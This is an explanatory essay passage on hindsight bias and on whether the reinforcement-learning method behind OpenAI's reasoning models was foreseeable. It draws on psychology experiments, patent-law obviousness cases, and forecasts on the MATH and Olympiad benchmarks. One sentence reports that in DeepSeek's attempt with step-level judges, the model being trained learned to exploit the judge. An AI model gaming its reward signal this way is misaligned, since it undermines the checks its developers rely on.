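The last column adds up to 171%, although all the students had the same facts about the campaign. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

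Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point relevance scale, students who were not told the outcome rated this fact 4.3, those told that the British had won rated it 5.8, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to read an account with its outcome and answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who had not been told it. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and reading an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points. The effect was uneven. For the Gurkha war, students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost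 the same as the 29.4% from students who had read no outcome. Fischhoff put this down to chance.

The third task is the closest to judging the researchers of 2022, because the judge knows the answer and has to work out what people without it could see. Fischhoff compared this task to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost.

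Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of their own predictions. Just before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such surprises.

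### The size of the effect

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that hindsight bias is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a gap of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

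Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events. The history of an invention is more like a real event. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), reports a preregistered test of 431 people in Brazil that found no significant difference between the groups and a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has nearly the same title and conclusion, so it may describe the same data.

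Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff that is closer to how people judge research. In the original, people who read descriptions of scientific experiments and saw the results found them less surprising than people who only considered those results as possibilities. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the repeat with 608 people found an effect size of 0.40. So hindsight bias probably does affect judgements about research, though usually less than Fischhoff's table suggests.

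### Inventions that nobody tried to predict

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) separates three kinds of hindsight bias. In memory distortion, people misremember their own predictions, as they did after Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. In inevitability, they come to believe the outcome had to happen. In foreseeability, they believe they could have predicted it themselves.

Someone who never tried to predict an invention has no prediction to misremember, so hindsight bias can only affect how inevitable or foreseeable the invention seems. This makes their judgement less reliable, because all of it is open to the bias. Higham et al. point out in *Auditory Hindsight Bias* that people who did make a prediction can sometimes recall it accurately, which protects that judgement from the bias.

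Memory can also mislead people about what others said. Roese and Vohs explain that learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. In one study, people who learned that a company's stock had risen or fallen thought mostly of facts that fitted the change. Ruthenis remembered repeated discussions in 2022 and 2023 of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which probably did take place. But people were also discussing explicit search, learned judges and bigger models, and after o1 there was less reason to remember how promising those had seemed.

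Past events seem inevitable because people make a coherent story out of them. Beforehand, people accept that many causes could lead to many results, but afterward they start from the one result that happened and collect its causes. It is easy to explain o1 this way. Chains of thought drew out reasoning, human feedback had already brought reinforcement learning to language models, and o1 combined the two. But the same ideas also led to OpenAI's verifiers and to many papers on search. People usually leave these out of the story because they did not produce o1.

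How foreseeable an outcome seems depends partly on how easily people can explain it. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Two reasons come to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for certainty. A method that can be described in one sentence is especially likely to seem foreseeable. DeepSeek's recipe, for example, takes a minute to understand, and understanding it feels much like having thought of it.

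Self-esteem also affects how foreseeable people think an event was. After a failure that was under their control, people tend to insist that nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to claim they knew all along. A researcher whose laboratory missed reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore has a motive to call it unforeseeable, and an outside commentator has a motive to call it obvious.

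Hindsight bias seems to be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate experiments in which people guessed a quantity for various objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. In the original experiments, people's guesses about new objects improved, but they also remembered their first guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. Researchers who have learned from o1 how reinforcement learning behaves can now make better predictions about it, but they may also find it harder to remember how little anyone knew in 2022.

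Roese and Vohs consider hindsight useful for planning but harmful for judging people who did not have it. Working out when a method first became possible is therefore a reasonable use of hindsight. John Schulman does this when he claims that a few people with full hindsight could have built something near GPT-3.5 in 2018. Saying that researchers in 2022 should have seen the method is a judgement about people, so it is subject to hindsight bias.

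### The legal test for obviousness

In the United States, a patent is valid only if the invention would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field. Karshtedt (2021) explains in *Nonobviousness* that the test is now what was obvious on the date the inventor applied, which a court may have to decide long afterwards. Judges have worried about hindsight for more than a century. In 1897 an appeals court ruled on a sewing machine improvement that by then looked very simple. It upheld the patent because a great many skilled mechanics had worked on such machines for 20 years without thinking of the improvement. One manufacturer later used it in more than nine million machines.

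The Supreme Court's main case, *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), concerned a plough whose blade could ride up over buried rocks. Graham swapped the positions of two parts, the shank and the hinge plate, and the plough lasted longer. At the time nobody fully understood why. His lawyer later argued that the new arrangement let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court decided that anyone who knew flexing was useful would immediately have thought of the swap, so the invention was obvious.

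In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that Graham's plough patent was invalid because the design was obvious. Lunney and Johnson object in *Not So Obvious After All* (2012) that the knowledge that flexing was useful came from Graham's own plough. In its opinion, the Court also warned against hindsight and recommended looking at evidence such as long-felt need, failure by others and commercial success.

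The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has handled patent cases since 1982, tried to guard against hindsight by requiring anyone who called a combination of old parts obvious to point to a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that this test could not be applied rigidly. The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor fixed to a bracket that did not move. Every part was already known, and the Court found the combination obvious.

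The Court's reasoning in *KSR* is useful outside the law. The Court said that a combination of known parts is probably obvious when the parts do what they did before and the result is predictable. An invention may also be obvious, it said, because it was obvious to try, if there was a need and a limited number of identified, predictable solutions. But the Court recognized that showing every part was known does not prove the combination was obvious, because nearly all inventions use known parts.

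The standard for obviousness in patent law has changed a great deal. Lunney and Johnson attribute nearly 65% of patent holders' losses on appeal to obviousness in the decades before 1982, 7.5% from 2004 to 2006, and just under 20% from 2008 to 2010. Holte and Sichelman (2019) also found a substantial rise in obviousness findings after *KSR* in *Cycles of Obviousness*. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an invention and disagree about whether it was obvious because they use different standards.

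### Mandel's mock jurors

The law professor Gregory Mandel tested how hindsight affects judgments of whether an invention was obvious, using two inventions from real lawsuits. One was a baseball marked with the finger positions for different pitches, so that players could learn without a coach, and the other was a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed in to make it taste salty. Some participants read about the problem and the existing products, then judged whether a solution would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Other participants also read the solution.

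For the baseball, 24% of participants who did not know the solution thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who knew it. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. Zura (2006), in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*, adds that participants who called an invention obvious were more confident when they knew the solution. Deciding as a jury did not reduce the bias. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, says the bias is stronger in judgements of obviousness than in other legal judgements.

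Lunney and Johnson think Mandel's design exaggerated the effect of hindsight bias. People who did not know the solution had to judge whether any solution would be obvious, while those who knew it judged that particular solution. Participants also had only about a page of information, much less than a real jury gets, so they may have relied on the solution because they understood little else.

Lunney and Johnson therefore ran their own test, using a cheap toothbrush that cleans both between and behind the teeth. Of the students who hadn't seen the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had seen it. The effect remained but was smaller. A third group learned that somebody had solved the problem and saw four possible designs, without knowing which was the real one. Only 38% of this group called the real design obvious. But 90% called the first design on the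 list obvious and 6% said the same of the last. The real design was second, so its position may explain much of the result.

The outsiders who guessed wrong about o1's recipe in September 2024 were in nearly the same position as the third group. They knew there was an answer and had several candidates to choose from.

### Warnings and other remedies

Telling people to ignore hindsight does very little. Mandel gave some participants a warning based on real jury instructions, and it did not reduce the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found the same in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, an experiment on negligence with mock jurors. In their case, a city had not paid staff to tend a bridge through the winter, and a flood wrecked the bridge. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that only 24% of people who did not know about the flood thought the city should hire the staff.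 According to Temple Law School's article of the same title, 57.7% of jurors who knew about the flood held the city liable, and 56% did so after a warning about hindsight.

In one commercial case, mock jurors showed less bias after a more vivid warning, in which the defence lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks". The second part of Zura's article reports that this approach did not work for judgments of obviousness. Fifty years after his first experiments, Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias.

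Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how something else could have happened. Physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though still some. Two or three alternatives work best, because struggling to think of a tenth makes all of them seem unlikely. However, in Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. Expertise may not protect against the bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no link.

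For o1, the exercise means explaining how learned judges or explicit search could have won instead. The case for learned judges is easy to make, because they had the better published results in 2022. Anyone who finds the alternative convincing should be less sure that the actual result was obvious.

In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting the decision in two, so that people judge whether a solution is obvious before they learn what it was. He considers this the only known way to remove hindsight bias. The same procedure would work for AI research if researchers estimated several methods' chances of success before anyone knew which would work.

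### Applying the legal signs to reasoning models

Mandel (2008), in *The Non-Obvious Problem*, thinks courts should give little weight to much of the objective evidence they use to judge whether an invention was obvious. Commercial success, the most common kind, can come from good marketing or a strong company. Failure by others is strong evidence only if they were skilled, worked on the same problem, and had enough time and money. Evidence of a long-felt need must meet similar conditions. Mandel also accepts evidence that earlier work discouraged people from trying the invention. When several people independently make the same invention at about the same time, courts sometimes treat this as a sign that it was obvious.

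These signs disagree about reinforcement learning for reasoning:

| Sign | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | AI companies had wanted better reasoning since at least 2021 | Hard to see, for any period when base models were strong enough |
| Failure by others | DeepSeek failed with small models | Little, because the models were probably too weak |
| Discouraging earlier work | Learned judges did better in DeepMind's 2022 comparison | Hard to see |
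| Suggestions in earlier work | *STaR* noted the link with reinforcement learning, and DeepMind trained on final answers | Obvious to try |
| Near-simultaneous invention | R1 and Kimi k1.5 appeared within days of each other | Easy to find once people knew that o1 worked |

The two signs about earlier work are the most informative, and they conflict. The method was obvious enough to try, but the published comparisons made it look like the second-best choice. Under the *KSR* standard, the need was clear and the known options were few, but the results were not predictable.

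The long-felt need is weaker evidence that the idea behind o1 wasn't obvious than it looks, because it counts only from when base models became strong enough for the idea to work, and that date is disputed. The most useful failures by others would be serious attempts made before o1 on a model as strong as GPT-4, but no company has published any.

Whether an idea was obvious also depends on how much time and money a person of ordinary skill is assumed to have. Mandel points out that courts have never settled whether an invention must be obvious immediately or whether it is enough that an ordinary researcher would find it with a year and millions of dollars. Reinforcement learning for reasoning might meet only the second standard, since a rich laboratory could have afforded it in 2022.

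Mandel also criticizes courts for basing the level of skill on the inventor. In a case about a treatment for ear infections, the Federal Circuit reasoned that a general practitioner could not have developed it, so the ordinary person must be a specialist. This reasoning makes almost any invention obvious. It is a similar mistake to call o1's method obvious to any competent researcher while picturing one who worked at OpenAI, had access to GPT-4 and already thought that models should spend longer on each answer.

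### GPT-3, from disappointing to obvious

Opinion about GPT-3 changed quickly after OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a blog post written two years later, Gwern recalls that many readers mocked the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. One post called the paper "A Disappointing Paper". Half a year after publication, users had seen what the model could do, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were explaining that they had predicted the result by extrapolating. By 2022, Gwern writes, people were calling it "boringly obvious" that a bigger model would do better and dismissing the work as mere engineering.

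Gwern argued in 2020 for making models bigger, so he has a stake in this story, and he does not count how many people changed their minds. The critics of 2020 and the unimpressed readers of 2022 may have been different people. Some of the change was also ordinary learning. By 2022 several organizations had trained similar models, so it really was obvious that the approach worked. The mistake is to conclude that it was already obvious in 2020.

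Gwern gives the rise of diffusion models after 2020 as a contrasting example. He had not seen anyone try to explain why people should have expected it. Roese and Vohs describe the same pattern in experiments, where a surprising result increases hindsight bias only if people can find a good explanation for it. GPT-3 had a simple explanation, since it was GPT-2 with more computing power. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has one too, so people should be more suspicious of feeling that it was obvious.

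### What the bias cannot show

People overrate how obvious past ideas were, but a particular idea may still have been easy to see. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan's team at OpenAI published curves showing that language models improve steadily with size. The curves predicted how well a model would guess the next token, but not what it would be able to do. Still, researchers who trusted them had good reason to expect a better model, so some of the people who later said they had predicted GPT-3 may have been telling the truth.

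Ideas that were obvious at the time also look obvious afterwards, so the feeling is still evidence, though weak. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an idea was obvious to experts when it became possible. Suppose also that 90% of such ideas look obvious later, and so do 60% of the ideas that were not obvious. If the idea looks obvious now, the chance that it was obvious then is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 39\%$$

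Without hindsight bias, perhaps only 20% of the ideas that were not obvious at the time would look obvious later. The fact that an idea looks obvious now would then raise the chance that it was obvious at the time to 66%.

The experiments don't give a reliable way to correct for the bias. Suppose somebody now thinks that an expert in 2022 should have given reinforcement learning for reasoning a 60% chance of a large gain. Knowing an outcome led Fischhoff's students to roughly double the odds they gave it, so reversing that effect would lower the estimate to about 43%. In Mandel's baseball experiment, hindsight increased the odds that a participant would call the solution obvious about tenfold, and reversing that would lower the estimate to about 13%. The second correction is rougher because Mandel counted people's verdicts instead of asking for probabilities. A 43% chance of a breakthrough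 would have justified a large research programme, while an idea with a 13% chance might have had to compete with several other good ones.

Lunney and Johnson make a related objection to the word "bias". They argue that it should mean a departure from the right answer, but the experiments only show that two groups answered differently. People who know the solution may sometimes be closer to the truth, because the solution helps them understand the problem. In both of Mandel's real cases, judges who had heard far more evidence than his participants still disagreed about whether the invention was obvious.

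## What could have been foreseen before reasoning models

Written, dated forecasts are free of hindsight. Before o1-preview came out in September 2024, several groups had published forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics, where reasoning models later made some of their largest gains. Most predicted a score or a date without specifying the method that would lead to it.

### The MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 competition problems whose answers a program can check. Given an hour to solve 20 of them, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, and a student who did not like mathematics solved 8. The best language model solved 6.9% of the test problems.

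Bigger models did only slightly better. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that pace, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases:

$$1.5\times10^{9}\times10^{26}\approx10^{35}\text{ parameters}$$

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark. They called this impractical and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, by taking the most common answer among many attempts. The extrapolation was too high by about 23 powers of ten, but the conclusion was sound, because Minerva owed much of its score to writing out its steps and training on a large amount of mathematical text.

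The 2021 experiments gave evidence both for and against Minerva's approach. Training on mathematics exercises let a 0.1-billion-parameter model do about as well as one 130 times larger, but models that wrote out a solution before answering did worse than models that answered immediately.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH dataset, commissioned forecasts of the record score on it through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual record was 50.3%. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that their forecasts were so high, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

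Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may explain part of the forecasting error. Steinhardt also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety estimated only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

Google happened to publish Minerva's score on the day the Hypermind forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too high. When a quantity moves in jumps, one release date can make a forecast badly wrong, so a single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill.

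The next forecasts were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023, and the actual record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023). The record at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The final median on Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, was 95%, but this is no evidence of foresight because forecasting stayed open until the day the question resolved.

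About 70% of the rise from 6.9% to 94.8% had happened by June 2023, 15 months before o1-preview. The share is still about 60% on a log-odds scale, which allows for points near the top being harder to gain. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore played no part in the Hypermind miss, which is evidence that people failed to foresee chains of thought and specialized training data.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

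The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test, because no AI system reached gold-medal standard until after o1 was released. It sets school students six problems over two days, and a gold medal usually requires four or five complete solutions.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened. The table adds the surprise in bits, $-\log_2 p$ for an outcome given probability $p$, so each extra bit means the group thought the outcome half as likely.

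| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| The MATH record | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| The record on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| The record on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |

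If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of this combination, and the experts' about one in 500. But faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so the four misses may count as little more than one miss. On the IMO question alone, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters did.

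The experts may just have been more optimistic about technology. They also forecast more carbon capture than the superforecasters did, at 0.60 million tonnes a year against 0.32 million. The actual figure for 2024 was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions that have resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the existing trend. That rule does well on average because most quantities do not jump, but it cannot foresee the jumps that do occur.

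In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) gave an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about AI risk, said the probability was at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He later accepted that he had lost the bet.

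Christiano's reasons are more informative than his number. In comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that his main worry had been a more traditional theorem prover, which writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve the hard combinatorics problems.

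Formal provers nearly won the bet for Yudkowsky. In July 2024, seven weeks before o1-preview, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its formal systems had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get nine hours for all six.

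A year later, language models that wrote ordinary prose won gold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results just after the 2025 closing ceremony, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that the medals were unofficial. Both models solved five problems but not the sixth, a hard combinatorics problem of the kind Christiano had doubted a language model could solve.

Forecasters were still unsure after o1. Days before the result, the market that Christiano had commented on gave a 45% chance of gold by the end of 2025. In October 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with a 25% chance of a date after October 2028. In December 2024, the median in Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025. Both Metaculus questions required a model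 that outsiders could use. OpenAI's model was experimental, and the company did not plan to release it for months, according to the announcement that Willison quotes on his blog.

A medal is also a noisy measure of ability, because the problems vary so much from year to year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have won silver or a perfect score. A forecast of 8% could therefore have been reasonable even though the event happened.

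Once people had seen the first reasoning models, they predicted the next year's progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who forecast scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the best score at the time was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 7 points too high on software repair and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The respondents were enthusiasts who expected rapid progress, so a more typical group might have done worse.

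Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. If scores rose faster than expected with less computing power than expected, the forecasters probably underrated improvements in methods.

### The rival routes to reasoning

Someone who expected a jump in 2024 still had to choose among several ways to get one. These were the most prominent routes, with some of their best public results before o1-preview:

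| Route | Public result before September 2024 |
|---|---|
| A learned judge that checks every step | 78.2% on MATH (May 2023) |
| Letting the model write and run code | 84.3% on MATH (August 2023) |
| Searching a tree of partial chains of thought | From 4% to 74% on a number puzzle (May 2023) |
| Formal proofs that a computer checks | One point short of IMO gold (July 2024) |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Errors on school word problems down from 41.5% to 23.5% (November 2022) |

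The results in the table come from different models and tests, so they don't allow a fair ranking of the five routes. DeepMind's 2022 experiment allowed a fair comparison on one test, and a learned judge did best. Even a forecaster who was certain that one of these routes would bring a large jump had no good reason to give reinforcement learning on final answers more than a one-in-five chance, and the published comparisons were a reason to give it less.

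Well-informed people expected the breakthrough to come from other methods. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, written after GPT-4 came out in 2023, correctly predicted the medal but named a search algorithm like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as the missing piece. It called it an obvious weakness that existing systems wrote one solution from start to finish and threw it away if it failed. OpenAI's reasoning models still write from start to finish, but they learned to notice a mistake and backtrack within a single text, so the search happens inside the chain of thought.

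DeepSeek tried two of the rival methods and described them under "Unsuccessful Attempts" in its first R1 report. One used a model to judge individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to label steps as right or wrong because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were expensive. The model being trained also learned to exploit the judge. DeepSeek still thought such judges were useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation during large-scale training.

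The other attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model break each answer into parts and explore different continuations, while a second model estimated which were promising. The answers found this way would then train both models, and the cycle would repeat. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, so there are about 43,000 possible sequences of three moves. A language model has roughly 100,000 options for each token, so there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek could not train a good enough second model to guide the search through so many possibilities.

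DeepSeek added that these failures do not prove the approaches cannot work. They do show that in 2024 a strong team that already had the right method still thought the alternatives were worth testing. Noam Brown had made a similar misjudgement at OpenAI when he expected reasoning to be a long research problem.

How foreseeable the method was also depends on how precisely a forecast had to describe it. A 2022 forecast that language models would improve by trial and error against automatic checks would have been right about both o1 and AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's two Olympiad systems, which learned by reinforcement learning with a proof checker supplying the reward. The *STaR* paper was reason enough to take that forecast seriously. It was harder to foresee that the model should write long ordinary text, without a judge scoring each step or a tree search, because several other approaches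 also looked attractive. Laboratories had to choose a specific approach because each needed its own software, data and staff.

### Whether the trends gave a warning

A forecaster who distrusts guesses about methods can watch broad measures of ability instead. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning training. Six months after o1-preview, the two trend lines were only four points apart, so the break was less obvious than it looks now. A single release can move the record that far, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did in November 2026 when it raised the record from 169 to 174, according to Epoch AI. A careful observer would have needed about a year of data to be confident that the slope had changed.

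METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows a similar bend. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model had a horizon of about an hour. At that pace, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Much else changed in those 20 months, including how much research AI systems did themselves, so reasoning training cannot explain all of the difference.

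Neither measure gave any warning before o1, because both track what released models can do and so miss methods used only inside a laboratory. Trends are useful for estimating how fast progress usually is and how often its pace has changed, but they cannot predict the month of a breakthrough.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden breaks in the history of other technologies. It measures a break by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once:

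$$\text{size in years}=\frac{\text{new value}-\text{value the old trend predicted}}{\text{old rate of progress per year}}$$

By this measure the November 2026 record was a small step. Its five-point gain over the previous record is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, even if the old trend had predicted no rise in between. AI Impacts found ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than 100 years of progress on at least one measure.

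One objection to the phrase "at least one measure" is that somebody who chooses the measure after the event can make almost any invention look sudden or gradual. The first atomic bombs cost so much that their explosive power per dollar was comparable with that of ordinary bombs, but fission fuel releases more than a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives. Both measures are valid, but only energy per kilogram explains why the bomb mattered, and a person plotting the price of explosives in 1940 would not have thought to plot it.

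Whether reasoning models look like a revolution or ordinary progress also depends on the choice of benchmark. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was very large on the AIME exam but modest on repairs to real software.

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by fixing the question in advance, so the MATH and IMO misses are better evidence than a graph drawn afterwards. But tournaments have a different selection effect. Researchers build benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail, which usually leaves a lot of room for a steep rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A steep climb on a two-year-old test may therefore be normal. The review also finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell which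 forecasters are well calibrated.

### Testing foresight with dated text

Almost nobody asked in 2022 which training method would work best, so few forecasts from that time exist. A researcher could now train a language model only on text up to January 2022, describe the competing methods to it, and ask for the probability that each would bring a large gain.

The main danger is that later information leaks into the training data. Websites update their old pages, and a few sentences about o1 on a page dated 2021 could reveal the answer. Asking the model about elections and disasters that happened after the cutoff would catch large leaks, though probably not small ones. The researcher also knows the outcome and may describe the winning route more carefully than the losing ones. To avoid this, someone who doesn't know which route won would have to write the descriptions, but such a person is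 hard to find because the whole field knows.

Testing a model on one breakthrough would prove little, because a model choosing at random among six routes would pick the right one 17% of the time. With ten breakthroughs and six candidates for each, it would get five or more right only about 1.5% of the time. Ten is realistic, since the transformer, diffusion models and chain-of-thought prompting would all qualify, but each breakthrough needs a list of rivals that looked credible at the time.

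*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, the benchmark closest to this experiment so far. Wu and colleagues collected 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines and turned them into 17,429 questions of four kinds. A model has to predict whether a result will happen, choose the method that will achieve it from four options, propose its own method, or predict the month. They compared each model's performance on results from before and after its training cutoff.

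OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did far worse on the other tasks. Its own proposals scored 5.0 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for agreement with what the scientists had done. It correctly predicted whether a result would happen 49.1% of the time, and none of the six models did much better than chance. Searching the web for material from before the cutoff helped but did not remove the gap.

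One question was about a new way to strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without further harm to breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025 and, when asked for a date, gave November 2029. The result appeared in December 2025.

Models scored high at choosing methods, but the correct method was always on the list, so they only had to recognize it. Finding o1's method in 2022 was closer to the open-ended task, in which models usually proposed something feasible that differed from what happened. Wu and colleagues gave the models' proposals between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility. Researchers in 2022 likewise had plenty of feasible ideas.

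All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by 36. This is partly because CUSP contains only results that had appeared by March 2026. The slow results that would balance the quick ones are missing, so even a perfect forecaster would look late. An error of $\Delta t$ months scores $e^{-0.1|\Delta t|}$, so a forecaster can also score fairly well just by knowing which months the benchmark covers. If the results were spread evenly over the 27 months, a person who answered "February 2025" every time would average about 0.55, while the best model, Meta's LLaMA 3.3, scored 0.50.

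CUSP tested some models trained before reasoning models appeared. One was GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, 11 months before o1-preview. It chose the right method 53% of the time, but nobody seems to have asked it to choose among the competing approaches to building reasoning models.

### Predicting links between ideas

Another kind of test looks at which concepts appear together in papers, rather than at what scientists say. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, built a network of quantum computing concepts from papers published between 1990 and 2023. Two concepts are linked once enough papers in a year mention both (two papers in the early 1990s, seven by 2023). A program then predicts which pairs will be linked one to five years later, and how many papers will mention both concepts.

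The most useful inputs describe the neighbourhood of a pair. One is the Adamic–Adar score, which counts the neighbours that two concepts $u$ and $v$ share and gives less weight to neighbours that are linked to everything:

$$A(u,v)=\sum_{w\in N(u)\cap N(v)}\frac{1}{\ln|N(w)|}$$

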